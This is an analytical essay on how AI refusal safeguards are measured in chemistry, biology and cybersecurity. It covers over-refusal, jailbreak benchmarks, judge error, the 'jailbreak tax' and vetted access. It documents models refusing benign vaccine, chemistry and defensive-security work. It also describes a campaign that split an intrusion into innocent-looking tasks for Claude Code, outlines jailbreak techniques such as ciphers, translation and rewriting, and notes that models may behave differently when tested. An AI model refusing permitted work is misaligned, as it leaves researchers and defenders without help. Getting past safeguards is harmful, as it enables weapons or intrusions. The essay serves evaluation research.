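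The best risk score on the leaderboard has since fallen to 8.24. Among newer models, Meta's Muse Spark scores 20.22 and Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning, scores 20.52. All these scores combine weapons with terrorism and crime. The leaderboard doesn't score chemical and biological prompts separately, so readers can't use it to judge how well current models do on them.

The nearest substitute is *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), which combined 180 pairs on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats from FORTRESS with 200 new prompts. Across ten commercial models, direct requests succeeded 33.8% of the time and the strongest jailbreak succeeded 86.0% of the time. Attack success rates for individual models ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small Mistral model. But the models date from 2025, and the rates combine all these threats, so they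 don't isolate chemistry and biology either.

FORTRESS is also a weak test of how models handle both adaptive attackers and ordinary researchers. Its adversarial prompts are single messages that were written with the help of earlier leading models and aren't adapted to the model being tested. Its benign prompts are probably too easy. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a later version for Korean settings, describes its benign prompts as sharing keywords with the adversarial ones but having "clearly innocent intent". The intent behind real research requests is often less clear. Claude Opus 4 refused about 2% of the benign prompts in FORTRESS, while Opus 4.5 refused 33% of those in RefusalBench. These are different versions, possibly behind different filters, but the gap is large enough that a low over-refusal score on FORTRESS shouldn't reassure a protein designer.

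### Thinner evidence for chemistry

There is less evidence about refusals in chemistry alone than in biology. Anthropic's public challenge used questions about chemical weapons, and Gray Swan publishes a separate per-attempt rate for chemical misuse, but neither shows how models respond to ordinary chemists.

The best evidence on that comes from a company that automates laboratory chemistry. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, asked 11 models how to make 282 substances. Fifty were benign, and the rest fell into five groups: substances banned in sport, poisons, explosives, controlled drugs and chemical-warfare agents. The researchers scored the models with an index similar in purpose to J:

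A = √(c × q)

where c is the share of benign requests that the model answered and q is its average refusal rate over the five other groups. Muse Spark 1.1 refused nearly everything, including about 95% of the benign requests, and its A was only about 0.23. J would be about 0.05, so the two measures agree on the fault but not on how severely to mark it.

GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 0.85, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 0.84. On a second set of 201 less familiar designer drugs, GPT-5.5 fell to 0.67 and Fable 5 only to 0.80. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 recognises known dangerous molecules without judging the risk of new ones. That is plausible, but the second set includes compounds that aren't controlled drugs, such as some peptides, and refusing those also raises a model's score. At the highest reasoning setting, Fable 5 refused every peptide and GPT-5.5 refused none, so some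 of Fable 5's lead may be over-refusal.

The index also does not account for partial disclosure, in which a model reveals relevant chemistry before it refuses or a filter cuts it off. A benchmark based only on how replies end would miss this. At the highest reasoning setting, partial disclosure occurred in 22% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies about the five non-benign groups. Wang and colleagues exclude these replies from the model's 63% refusal rate. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to about 48%.

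Fable 5 also refused harmless questions that weren't about making anything. In a test of basic chemistry, such as counting the rings in a molecule, it refused between 38 and 75 of 800 questions, and refused more when it reasoned for longer. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, refused to say whether a nerve agent has a detectable odour, which matters to people who design protective equipment. Opus 4.5 had refused none of the questions about hazardous compounds.

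Larger chemical tests exist but provide only limited evidence. ChemSafetyBench, from 2024, has over 30,000 samples, but the review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) calls the benchmark's findings provisional because they had not passed peer review. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that most models failed to refuse harmful requests on two chemical tests, but those models are now more than a year old. None of these tests holds the task constant and changes only the risk, as RefusalBench does.

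### What over-refusal costs

In the most serious reported case, Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. It is unclear from the summary how long the problem lasted or whether it delayed the response, so the harm is hard to judge. But a delay would matter most during an outbreak, and almost nobody would want to block these researchers.

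Smaller cases suggest that the CDC's experience was not isolated. In May 2026, forum user pell reported in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that a one-line question about developing a hantavirus vaccine had paused a chat with Opus 4.7. A scientist who was designing a Lassa fever vaccine, which the Nigerian government had called for, asks in *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers* what happens when safeguards restrict research meant to prevent disease.

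Companies have chosen different compromises. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford as saying that the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. Anthropic's position is easier to defend if even a small chance of helping with a biological weapon outweighs a great deal of lost research, but nobody has measured the risk or the lost research well enough to settle whether it does.

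Anthropic reduces the burden of refusals by switching models. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Fable falls back to the older Opus 4.8 for most requests about biology and chemistry. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, at the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 refused only about 24% of requests for the non-benign substances, compared with 94% for Fable 5. Because Opus 4.8 refuses far less, the fallback has to protect people mainly by being less capable. Test records need to show which model replied, because counting such an exchange as either a refusal or an answer by Fable would be misleading.

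### The case for vetted access

A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme can ask a question in the same words, so a better classifier of words can only partly solve the problem. The missing information is who is asking and why, and a user can't prove that just by stating it. In a smaller experiment, Weidener and colleagues told two Claude models that the user was a credentialed researcher at a regulated institution. The models still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt. These refusals are frustrating for real researchers but sensible, because an attacker could make the same claim.

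Under vetted access, a company verifies a user's identity and institution outside the conversation, then loosens the safeguards for that user and keeps the strict ones for everyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run such programmes, according to The Irish Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies can build on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous biological material.

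At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-Rosalind, a restricted-access OpenAI model, refused about 16% of the non-benign chemical requests in tests by Wang and colleagues, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5. The difference was much smaller on benign requests, at 2% against 7%. Vetted users therefore mainly gain help with substances that a company would not want everyone to ask about, which makes a vetting mistake much more serious than an ordinary missed refusal.

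Credentials don't prove good intentions either. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research with Claude, some of it by scientists and state-backed groups. In *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, Leong (2026) describes a user affiliated with a military research institute who sought help with a grant application for work on making a virus more transmissible. When Claude refused, the user tried to get around the block by using less restricted models. The user's affiliation was part of what made the request alarming, yet a programme that checked only for a research affiliation could have admitted them. Vetting has to cover the project as well as the person, and monitoring has to continue after approval.

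Small laboratories are harder to vet than large drug companies, which have compliance staff and written protocols that an AI company can inspect. A university group answering an urgent call for a vaccine may have neither. If approval takes weeks, the researchers who most need an exception during an outbreak will still get the same refusals as everyone else.

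## Refusal in cybersecurity, where most who ask are defenders

A port scanner is a program that finds a computer network's open entry points, which a security team can then close or a criminal can use to get in. Biology has similar overlaps, but in cybersecurity far more of the people who ask AI models for help have legitimate reasons. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the people who ask as overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. The paper gives no count, but the claim is easy to believe.

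When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate requests. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 security requests come from attackers, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It blocks 95 requests from attackers and 4,995 from other people, so about 98% of blocked requests are legitimate.

Defenders also sound like attackers, because they have to study the same tools. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused requests with security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. System hardening, which means closing weak points before an attacker finds them, had one of the highest refusal rates, at 43.8%.

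Such refusals have already hindered defenders during a real attack. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models then refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, and that the company switched to open-weight models.

### CyberSecEval and openly malicious requests

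Meta's CyberSecEval includes a basic test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks. Meta's researchers wrote fragments by hand and combined them into requests for help with attacks listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. One language model varied the wording, and another judges whether each answer would help an attacker. A companion test measures over-refusal by sending harmless security requests and counting how many the tested model declines.

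CyberSecEval has since grown into a larger suite. UK AISI's *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation of the current version, also covers malware analysis, insecure code and a simulated phishing exchange over several messages. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis includes a version of CyberSecEval, but its combined score doesn't show how a model did on the cyber part.

The two refusal tests leave out the large area between openly malicious and plainly harmless requests. Saebo and colleagues object that tests like these usually rely on openly malicious requests, such as requests for malware, whereas a real request often doesn't show whether the user is an attacker or a defender. Refusing by subject doesn't solve this, because an explanation of how ransomware works has the same subject as working ransomware but can't lock a hospital's files. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions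 in Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes judging requests on several dimensions of their value to attackers and defenders.

### Separate scores for the request and the answer

Oathout and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments. In September 2026 the company sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged an answer a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

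What Scale calls the leading open-weight model had the highest violation rate, 44%. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, which is at most 18 answers. But the test was static and single-turn, so the low rates are little evidence that a model would withstand a persistent attacker. FAR.AI, for example, used an automated search and put the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5, a closed model, at $206.

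In its fuller red-teaming, Scale scores the request and the answer separately. Graders rate how harmful the request is before they read the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious and a harmless one can do the reverse. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Someone who receives an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target.

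The two scores together decide how serious a failure is. If a user asks for help checking their own code and the model returns a working attack tool, Scale records a medium finding. The same tool is a critical finding if the user named a target. Scale also writes each topic in four ways to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, a method similar to the matched prompts used in biology.

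This is a clear improvement on a single yes-or-no verdict, though the request score has a weakness. Scale tells graders to ignore cover stories and score what a request actually asks for, but they have only the user's word for whose code the user wants to check. An attacker who lies about this would get the same tool, and the finding would be rated less severe. The severity rating therefore measures how badly the model behaved given what it was told, and may understate the risk to a victim.

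### Testing the model as an agent

Scale recommends testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having cyber experts judge what it built. Scale has a commercial interest in this advice because customers would find such tests harder to run alone, and its own headline percentages come from the simpler kind of test. Good independent evidence still supports the advice.

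Saebo and colleagues ran ten models as agents on 430 vulnerable pieces of software, with three tasks for each. The first was to find and explain a flaw. The second was to write a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real, and the third was to write an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something like gain unauthorised access. Three security experts rated every proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would take less work to turn into a weapon. The researchers counted all the explanations as safe, along with the proofs of concept rated 1 or 2, which made 587 safe tasks and 703 risky ones.

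A model that could tell these apart would refuse far more of the higher-rated proofs of concept than of the lower-rated ones, but none of the seven closed models did.

| Model | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
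| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |

Opus 4.8 had it the wrong way round. The three open-weight models refused at most ten of the 1,290 tasks each.

As a summary measure, Saebo and colleagues use what amounts to Youden's J, the share of safe tasks the model accepted plus the share of risky ones it refused, minus 1. A crude rule that accepts every request for an explanation and refuses everything else would score

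430/587 + 703/703 − 1 = 0.733

No model beat that rule. GPT-6 Astra came closest, at 0.724, because it followed almost exactly the same rule and also refused five explanations. (The experts' ratings are themselves uncertain. Pairs of raters put a proof of concept on the same side of the line 82.4% of the time. But disagreement at the margin can't explain why five models refused all 157 of the lower-risk ones.)

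Filters run by the companies, including automatic switches to an older model, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. These filters stopped Astra immediately in 863 of 865 cases, but Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra left a working proof of concept or exploit in the agent's files before the refusal. A test that checks only for refusals would count all 12 as successes for the safeguards.

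Unlike chatbots, agents can also inspect the system they are working on, but they seem to make little use of this information when deciding whether to refuse. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) found that refusals depended almost entirely on the user's request and hardly at all on the context in which the agent was acting. Saebo and colleagues also found that changing the request had large effects. On a subset of 50 tasks, adding an innocent-sounding reason for the work cut GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal of risky requests from 54.5% to 20.8%. The same addition made Opus 5.5 more cautious, lowering its acceptance of safe requests from 53.4% to 37.0%.

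Those additions were the closest the study came to an attack, and nobody revised them in response to a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all 703 risky tasks, but AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

### A harmful project made of ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group broke into a handful of its targets. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

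The operators deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and they split the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate. A refusal benchmark could have included every one of those tasks and still failed to detect the attack. It might even have labeled some of them harmless and scored Claude higher for helping.

Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Monitoring therefore cut the campaign short but did not prevent the intrusions. Claude's mistakes also hindered the group, since it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this, and its report doesn't give the number of tasks Claude refused, so outsiders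 can't calculate a refusal rate for the campaign.

A little probability shows why activity over time can reveal what a single message can't. Let L be how many times likelier a request is to come from an attacker than from a defender. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, then

odds of an attacker = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker and every request in a project has an L of 2. After one request, the chance that the user is an attacker is 0.2%, far too low to justify blocking them. After ten such requests it is about 51%, and after 20 it is 99.9%. Real requests within a project are related, so the evidence would build up more slowly, but a filter that judges each message separately would not accumulate it at all.

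Attackers can also make the evidence harder to collect by splitting requests across accounts. If the ten requests come from five accounts, two from each, the chance for any one account is 0.4%. Scale's graders score a conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count the same as providing the tool. That would catch a project divided within one conversation, but GTG-1002 had software that combined results from many sessions, so a grader reading any one of them would have seen only part of the attack.

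The pieces aren't equally dangerous, and Saebo and colleagues measured how much some of them contribute. They gave two open-weight models a working proof of concept and asked for an exploit. With proofs of concept from the highest risk level, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 when it started from nothing. For the level below, it succeeded on 17 of 24, compared with 14. An attacker could get a proof of concept from one company's model and finish the exploit with another's, and neither company would see the whole project.

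OpenAI includes this danger in its threat model for GPT-6 Astra, which covers permissible steps that a user combines across sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company now gives its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk. It doesn't give a detection rate for divided projects, which readers would need to judge whether the monitors work.

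### Safeguard tests and capability tests

Published cyber scores are easy to misread because some measure what a model can do and others measure what a company lets users do with it. OpenAI has used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, for both purposes. Astra scored 100% with the looser settings that OpenAI gives vetted defenders. When OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no exploits that met its criteria on the same benchmark. Quoting only the 100% score would make the public product sound far more dangerous than it is.

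The test of old jailbreaks was static. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that obtained help with exploits, and the company says it has put mitigations in place. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but other safeguards still need to stop roughly one request in 12.

Government testers have also examined open-weight models. In July 2026 CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, allowed it to help develop exploits. CAISI and AISI later found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. Similarly, the newer GLM 5.3 refused nothing in tests by Saebo and colleagues.

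But a model that refuses little may also be less capable. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve full control on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable comparison models averaged 20. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models in the comparison, so we can't use the figures to compare what an ordinary user could get from each product.

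The difference in ability also limits one of Scale's arguments. Oathout and colleagues reason that a refused attacker will turn to a more permissive model, so refusing a basic question protects no one. They are surely right about basic questions, and the argument holds to some extent for harder requests, since the open-weight models in Saebo and colleagues' tests completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. But the argument is much weaker for the hardest exploits, where a closed model's refusal may deny an attacker something that open models can't yet supply.

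Defenders also lose that help unless the company has vetted them. OpenAI measured how often its models completed defensive work under standard access and under Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted security workers.

| Task | Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
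| Authorised attack exercises | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Authorised attack exercises | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The low figures for standard access fit the refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded. A defender without approval can get very little help proving that a flaw is real, which is often how a security team persuades someone to fix it. Daybreak Blue restores most of that help but keeps some limits. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even with the looser settings.

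Vetted access suits cybersecurity for the same reason it suits biology, but far more people need it, so there are far more approved accounts to steal. OpenAI plans for this threat and gives individual members only standard access unless they turn on its stronger account security.

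## Whether a successful attack yields dangerous help

Testers can run an exploit written by a model to see whether it works, but they can't safely try out an answer about a biological weapon. Most tests therefore count an attack as successful if a judge thinks the answer looks harmful. A serious objection to the results of adaptive attacks is that a model can stop refusing and still give the attacker nothing of value.

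Weighing the objection requires distinguishing compliance, quality and uplift. Compliance means the model tried to do what the user asked. Quality means the answer was correct and specific. Uplift means the answer enabled someone to do something they couldn't otherwise have done. Faulty instructions show compliance without quality, and a good summary of a library book shows both but provides little uplift. Refusal rates and many attack success rates measure only compliance.

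### Judges that counted too many successes

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT partly because they could not reproduce a paper's claim that simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. The paper printed the opening of what looked like bomb-making instructions, but when Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full replies, most were vacuous or incoherent.

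To check the automated judges, the researchers had five people rate 1,361 replies to jailbroken requests, then compared the median human rating with the scores of several judges. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the human one, with both scored from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of jailbreaks agreed with the human ranking (Spearman's coefficient).

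| Judge | Bias | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Counting an attack as successful when the response contained no refusal phrases overstated success by almost half the scoring scale. This method also tended to rank less useful jailbreaks higher, so a researcher who relied on it could have chosen the wrong attack to improve.

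The main measure in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) is still whether a reply of at least ten characters contains none of 30 refusal phrases, though the paper also reports results from a language-model judge.

Even a perfect StrongREJECT score is poor evidence that an attack yields dangerous help. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that graders could check the replies and nobody would learn anything dangerous from the published replies.

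### False successes in a long search

A judge with a small error rate can still produce mostly false successes when real ones are rare. Suppose an attacker makes N attempts, of which T really succeed. If the judge catches a share r of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, then the share of reported successes that are real is

precision = rT / (rT + f(N − T))

If 50 of 10,000 attempts really succeed, a judge that catches all 50 but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers will also report 199 false successes. Only about a fifth of the 249 reported successes would then be real.

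A judge's error rate can exceed 2%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The best judge splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set as successful, and 3.9% in the other. Only 64.7% of the successes that the weakest judge reported in the second set were real.

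At a false-positive rate of 3.9%, the example above would have 388 false successes, and only 11% of reported successes would be real. But Mu's second set contains no refusals, and most failures in a real search may well be plain refusals, which are much easier to judge. If 9,000 of the 9,950 failures were refusals and the judge got them all right, there would be about 37 false successes, and 57% of reported successes would be real. A judge's precision therefore depends on the attack as well as the judge, so a figure from one study can't be assumed to hold in another.

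*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models and found that four widely used automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the refusals that are easy to classify, so the result makes the judges look worse than they are. But flagged answers are the ones counted in a reported attack success rate.

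Judging errors also accumulate when a researcher counts an attack as successful if any one attempt at a harmful goal succeeds. If 100 attempts all fail and the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly marking each one a success, there is an 87% chance that it will mark at least one as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that attacks that send many variants of a request, up to 10,000 here, gained the most from such errors.

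A second judge would cut the 199 false successes to about four if its errors were independent of the first judge's. Judges' errors often aren't independent, though. In Franco's earlier three-judge check, one judge agreed with nearly every success that the attack software reported. Having people read the 249 flagged answers would be more reliable, and far less work than having them read 10,000.

Judge error can't explain the largest results, however. If a judge catches every real success and wrongly flags 5.8% of failures as successes, a measured success rate of 7% per attempt could mean a true rate of 1.3%. But the 87.54% that Golchin and Wetter measured after one rewriting of AdvBench would fall only to about 87%. FAR.AI's judges made the opposite mistake of missing real successes.

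### The accuracy a model loses under attack

A reply can be a real attempt to help and still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how often this happens by using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless subjects, such as school mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get the answers back. The tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys:

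tax = (accuracy before − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before

Accuracy under attack is measured only on the questions the model answers, so refusals don't affect the tax. If a model gets 90% of questions right normally and 60% of those it answers under attack, the tax is one third.

Across eight attacks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear relationship to how often an attack got past the refusal. The tax tended to be low for attacks that left the question intact and was highest for those in which another language model rewrote the request. Rewriting may explain part of that loss, since rewording can remove a detail needed to solve the problem, although the researchers told some of the rewriting models not to change the question. The tax was at most 26% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the attacks had to get past the model's own safety training rather than an artificial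 refusal.

This seems to conflict with StrongREJECT, where attacks that used a language model to rewrite the request scored best. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the difference in scoring probably matters too. StrongREJECT's judge rates how specific and convincing an answer is, so a confident wrong answer can score well, while answers to mathematics problems can be checked against an answer key.

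The best evidence for stronger models comes from Anthropic. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and gave the models five multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers, not academic papers. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Even under attack, Opus 4.6 at that setting outscored an unattacked Sonnet 4.5 on every test.

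Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability when they compared Llama models of three sizes. The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the text with a cipher, and Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. None of the 28 needs a language model to write it, so the study leaves out the rewriting attacks that had the highest tax in 2025. The 7.7% is good evidence that strong models cope with disguised text, but not that they cope with every kind of attack.

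The average also obscures the attack that should worry developers most. An automated technique that Davies and colleagues published in February 2026 reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at the highest reasoning setting. It got past Anthropic's classifier in 92% to 100% of attempts on 25 harmful biology prompts sent to three Claude models. Most of the other jailbreaks no longer get past the classifier, so their effect on accuracy matters less.

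Jailbreaks can reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test where the model had to act as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average, even on a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. Small errors may compound over many steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten 60% of the time. If an attack lowers its accuracy per step by 7.7%, it completes all ten only 27% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it, and they warn developers not to rely on this loss of performance as a safeguard.

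### Novices in a laboratory

None of these studies measures uplift, because that requires people to try to do something with the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet. The tasks modelled the stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

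The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial comes close to testing what a novice could do after getting past them. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This is evidence against the idea that a compliant chatbot gives a beginner the skills of a virologist. Models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and jailbreaks did not cause these errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone work teaches manual technique better than text does.

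But nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. At the internet group's success rate, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

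The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059). Those with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

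The participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the stages into one project. None of them was a trained biologist, who could have spotted a wrong reagent and asked again. The models are now old, and as of October 2026 there was no known comparable trial of newer ones.

### Accurate answers in real conversations

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. According to Digital Trends, biology and terrorism experts who later examined some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) adds that these seem to have been real users, not testers, and that OpenAI told the Journal most of the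 questions were about poisons.

Those conversations began in the same summer as the laboratory trial. The experts' judgment that the answers were good is compatible with the trial's finding on uplift, because a novice may be unable to carry out instructions that an expert finds accurate. It's unclear from the news accounts how many conversations the experts read or how those were chosen, so we can't estimate how often ChatGPT's answers were that good.

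Coverage of the story also conflated separate findings. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gives an attack success rate of 88% in its headline. That figure matches the highest rate in Conley and Chang's test for Cisco, which covered many subjects, so it isn't a success rate for biological weapons. It also doesn't come from the conversations that the experts read.

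AI companies often reply that such answers only repeat public information. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, attributes this reply to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This claim about uplift is partly right, and Pearl likewise judges that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. But a chatbot can also give users information they wouldn't know to look up in a book. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one chatbot, told the Times that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it".

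Researchers also disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill protects us. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security, and cites a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the chemistry to build a bomb. The models RAND tested date from 2024, and one man's success doesn't show that most people could do the same with a virus. But a trial of 153 paid volunteers could easily miss someone that unusual.

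### How much of the gap survives

The quality of the help depends heavily on the attack. If a fifth of the successes in Golchin and Wetter's 87.54% are judge errors, and the rest lose 26% of their accuracy, the most that Claude 3.5 Haiku lost, the attacker still gets about 52% of what an unprotected model would give. That is far above the 3.86% success rate for the original prompts. With a 92% loss of accuracy, the attacker gets only about 6%, which is close to that rate. Golchin and Wetter used a language model to rewrite the requests, so a 92% loss is not far-fetched, but nobody has measured the loss for their attack.

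The objection that a successful attack may not yield dangerous help is much weaker against red teams that checked quality, as AISI and Anthropic did by comparing jailbroken answers with those of a model without safeguards. It is also weak in cybersecurity, where a program either works or doesn't. It is strongest for hedged answers to biology questions, whose content evaluators often don't grade.

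Low uplift makes a jailbreak less worrying, but it doesn't make the refusal rate a better measure. If an answer would be useless to an attacker, refusing to give it prevents no harm, yet a benchmark full of such questions would still reward the refusals. Uplift can also rise while the safeguards stay the same, because a jailbreak that gave a novice little help in 2025 may give much more on a stronger model. This is why OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5 while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm.

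## How to build a test that resists overfitting

A safety test that is accurate when it first appears can be misleading a year later. One reason is contamination. Websites and papers reproduce public prompts, and developers train later models on those pages, so a new model may have learned the test. Deniz and colleagues report that models now average at least 99% on the safety tests in one framework, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Contamination may explain some of that, but so could better training, and the scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

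Developers can also patch the attacks that a test contains, as the retests of published defences showed.

A third route to overfitting needs no training on the test. A company usually trains many versions of a model and releases one. Suppose it tests 20 versions on the same 200 prompts, and each version would refuse 95% of all requests of that kind. If luck affects each version's score independently, the best of the 20 scores will average about 97.6%. The company releases that version, and its failure rate seems to have halved although nothing improved. Real versions share many of their failures, so the inflation is usually smaller. Retesting the chosen version on new prompts removes this inflation.

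Finally, a model may recognise that someone is testing it and act more cautiously than it would with a real user.

### Models that recognise a test

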